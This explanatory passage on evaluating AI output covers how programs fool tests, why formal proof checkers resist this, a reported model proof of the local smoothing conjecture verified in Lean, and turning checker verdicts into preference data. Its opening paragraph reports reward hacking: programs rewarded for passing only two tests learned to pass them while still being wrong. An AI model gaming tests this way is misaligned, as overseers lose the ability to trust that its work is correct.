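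Programs can fool tests in the same way they fool people, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing only two tests. The official tests, which averaged 34 per problem, caught many of the errors. A program that passes all the official tests for a problem may still be wrong, but in far fewer ways.

Proof checkers are much harder to fool. Somebody must first write the proof in a formal language, where each step has to follow from earlier steps or accepted axioms by a fixed rule. The checker tests each step and rejects the proof if any of them fails. It works the same way for a school exercise and a proof that no living mathematician could have found. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually far easier than following the proof.

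On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI, 2026). A version in Lean, a proof-checking language, followed a day later. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

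So a model trained largely on human text produced a response that no human had managed to write in 35 years, and a program with no mathematical insight could confirm it was correct. This counts against any general claim that a model's output can't go beyond what people have done.

However, the checker only passes or fails a proof, and nobody compared this one with a rival, so it isn't preference data. We therefore can't conclude from it that human evaluators would have picked this proof over a convincing but flawed one, as RLHF would have required.

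Developers could turn a proof checker's verdicts into comparisons by pairing an accepted proof with a rejected one and marking the accepted proof as preferred. The labels would then be correct regardless of the evaluators' abilities, as they were with the oracle in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, and coverage would be the main remaining limit. But a checker accepts valid proofs whether or not they are readable, so a human would still have to choose between two valid ones.
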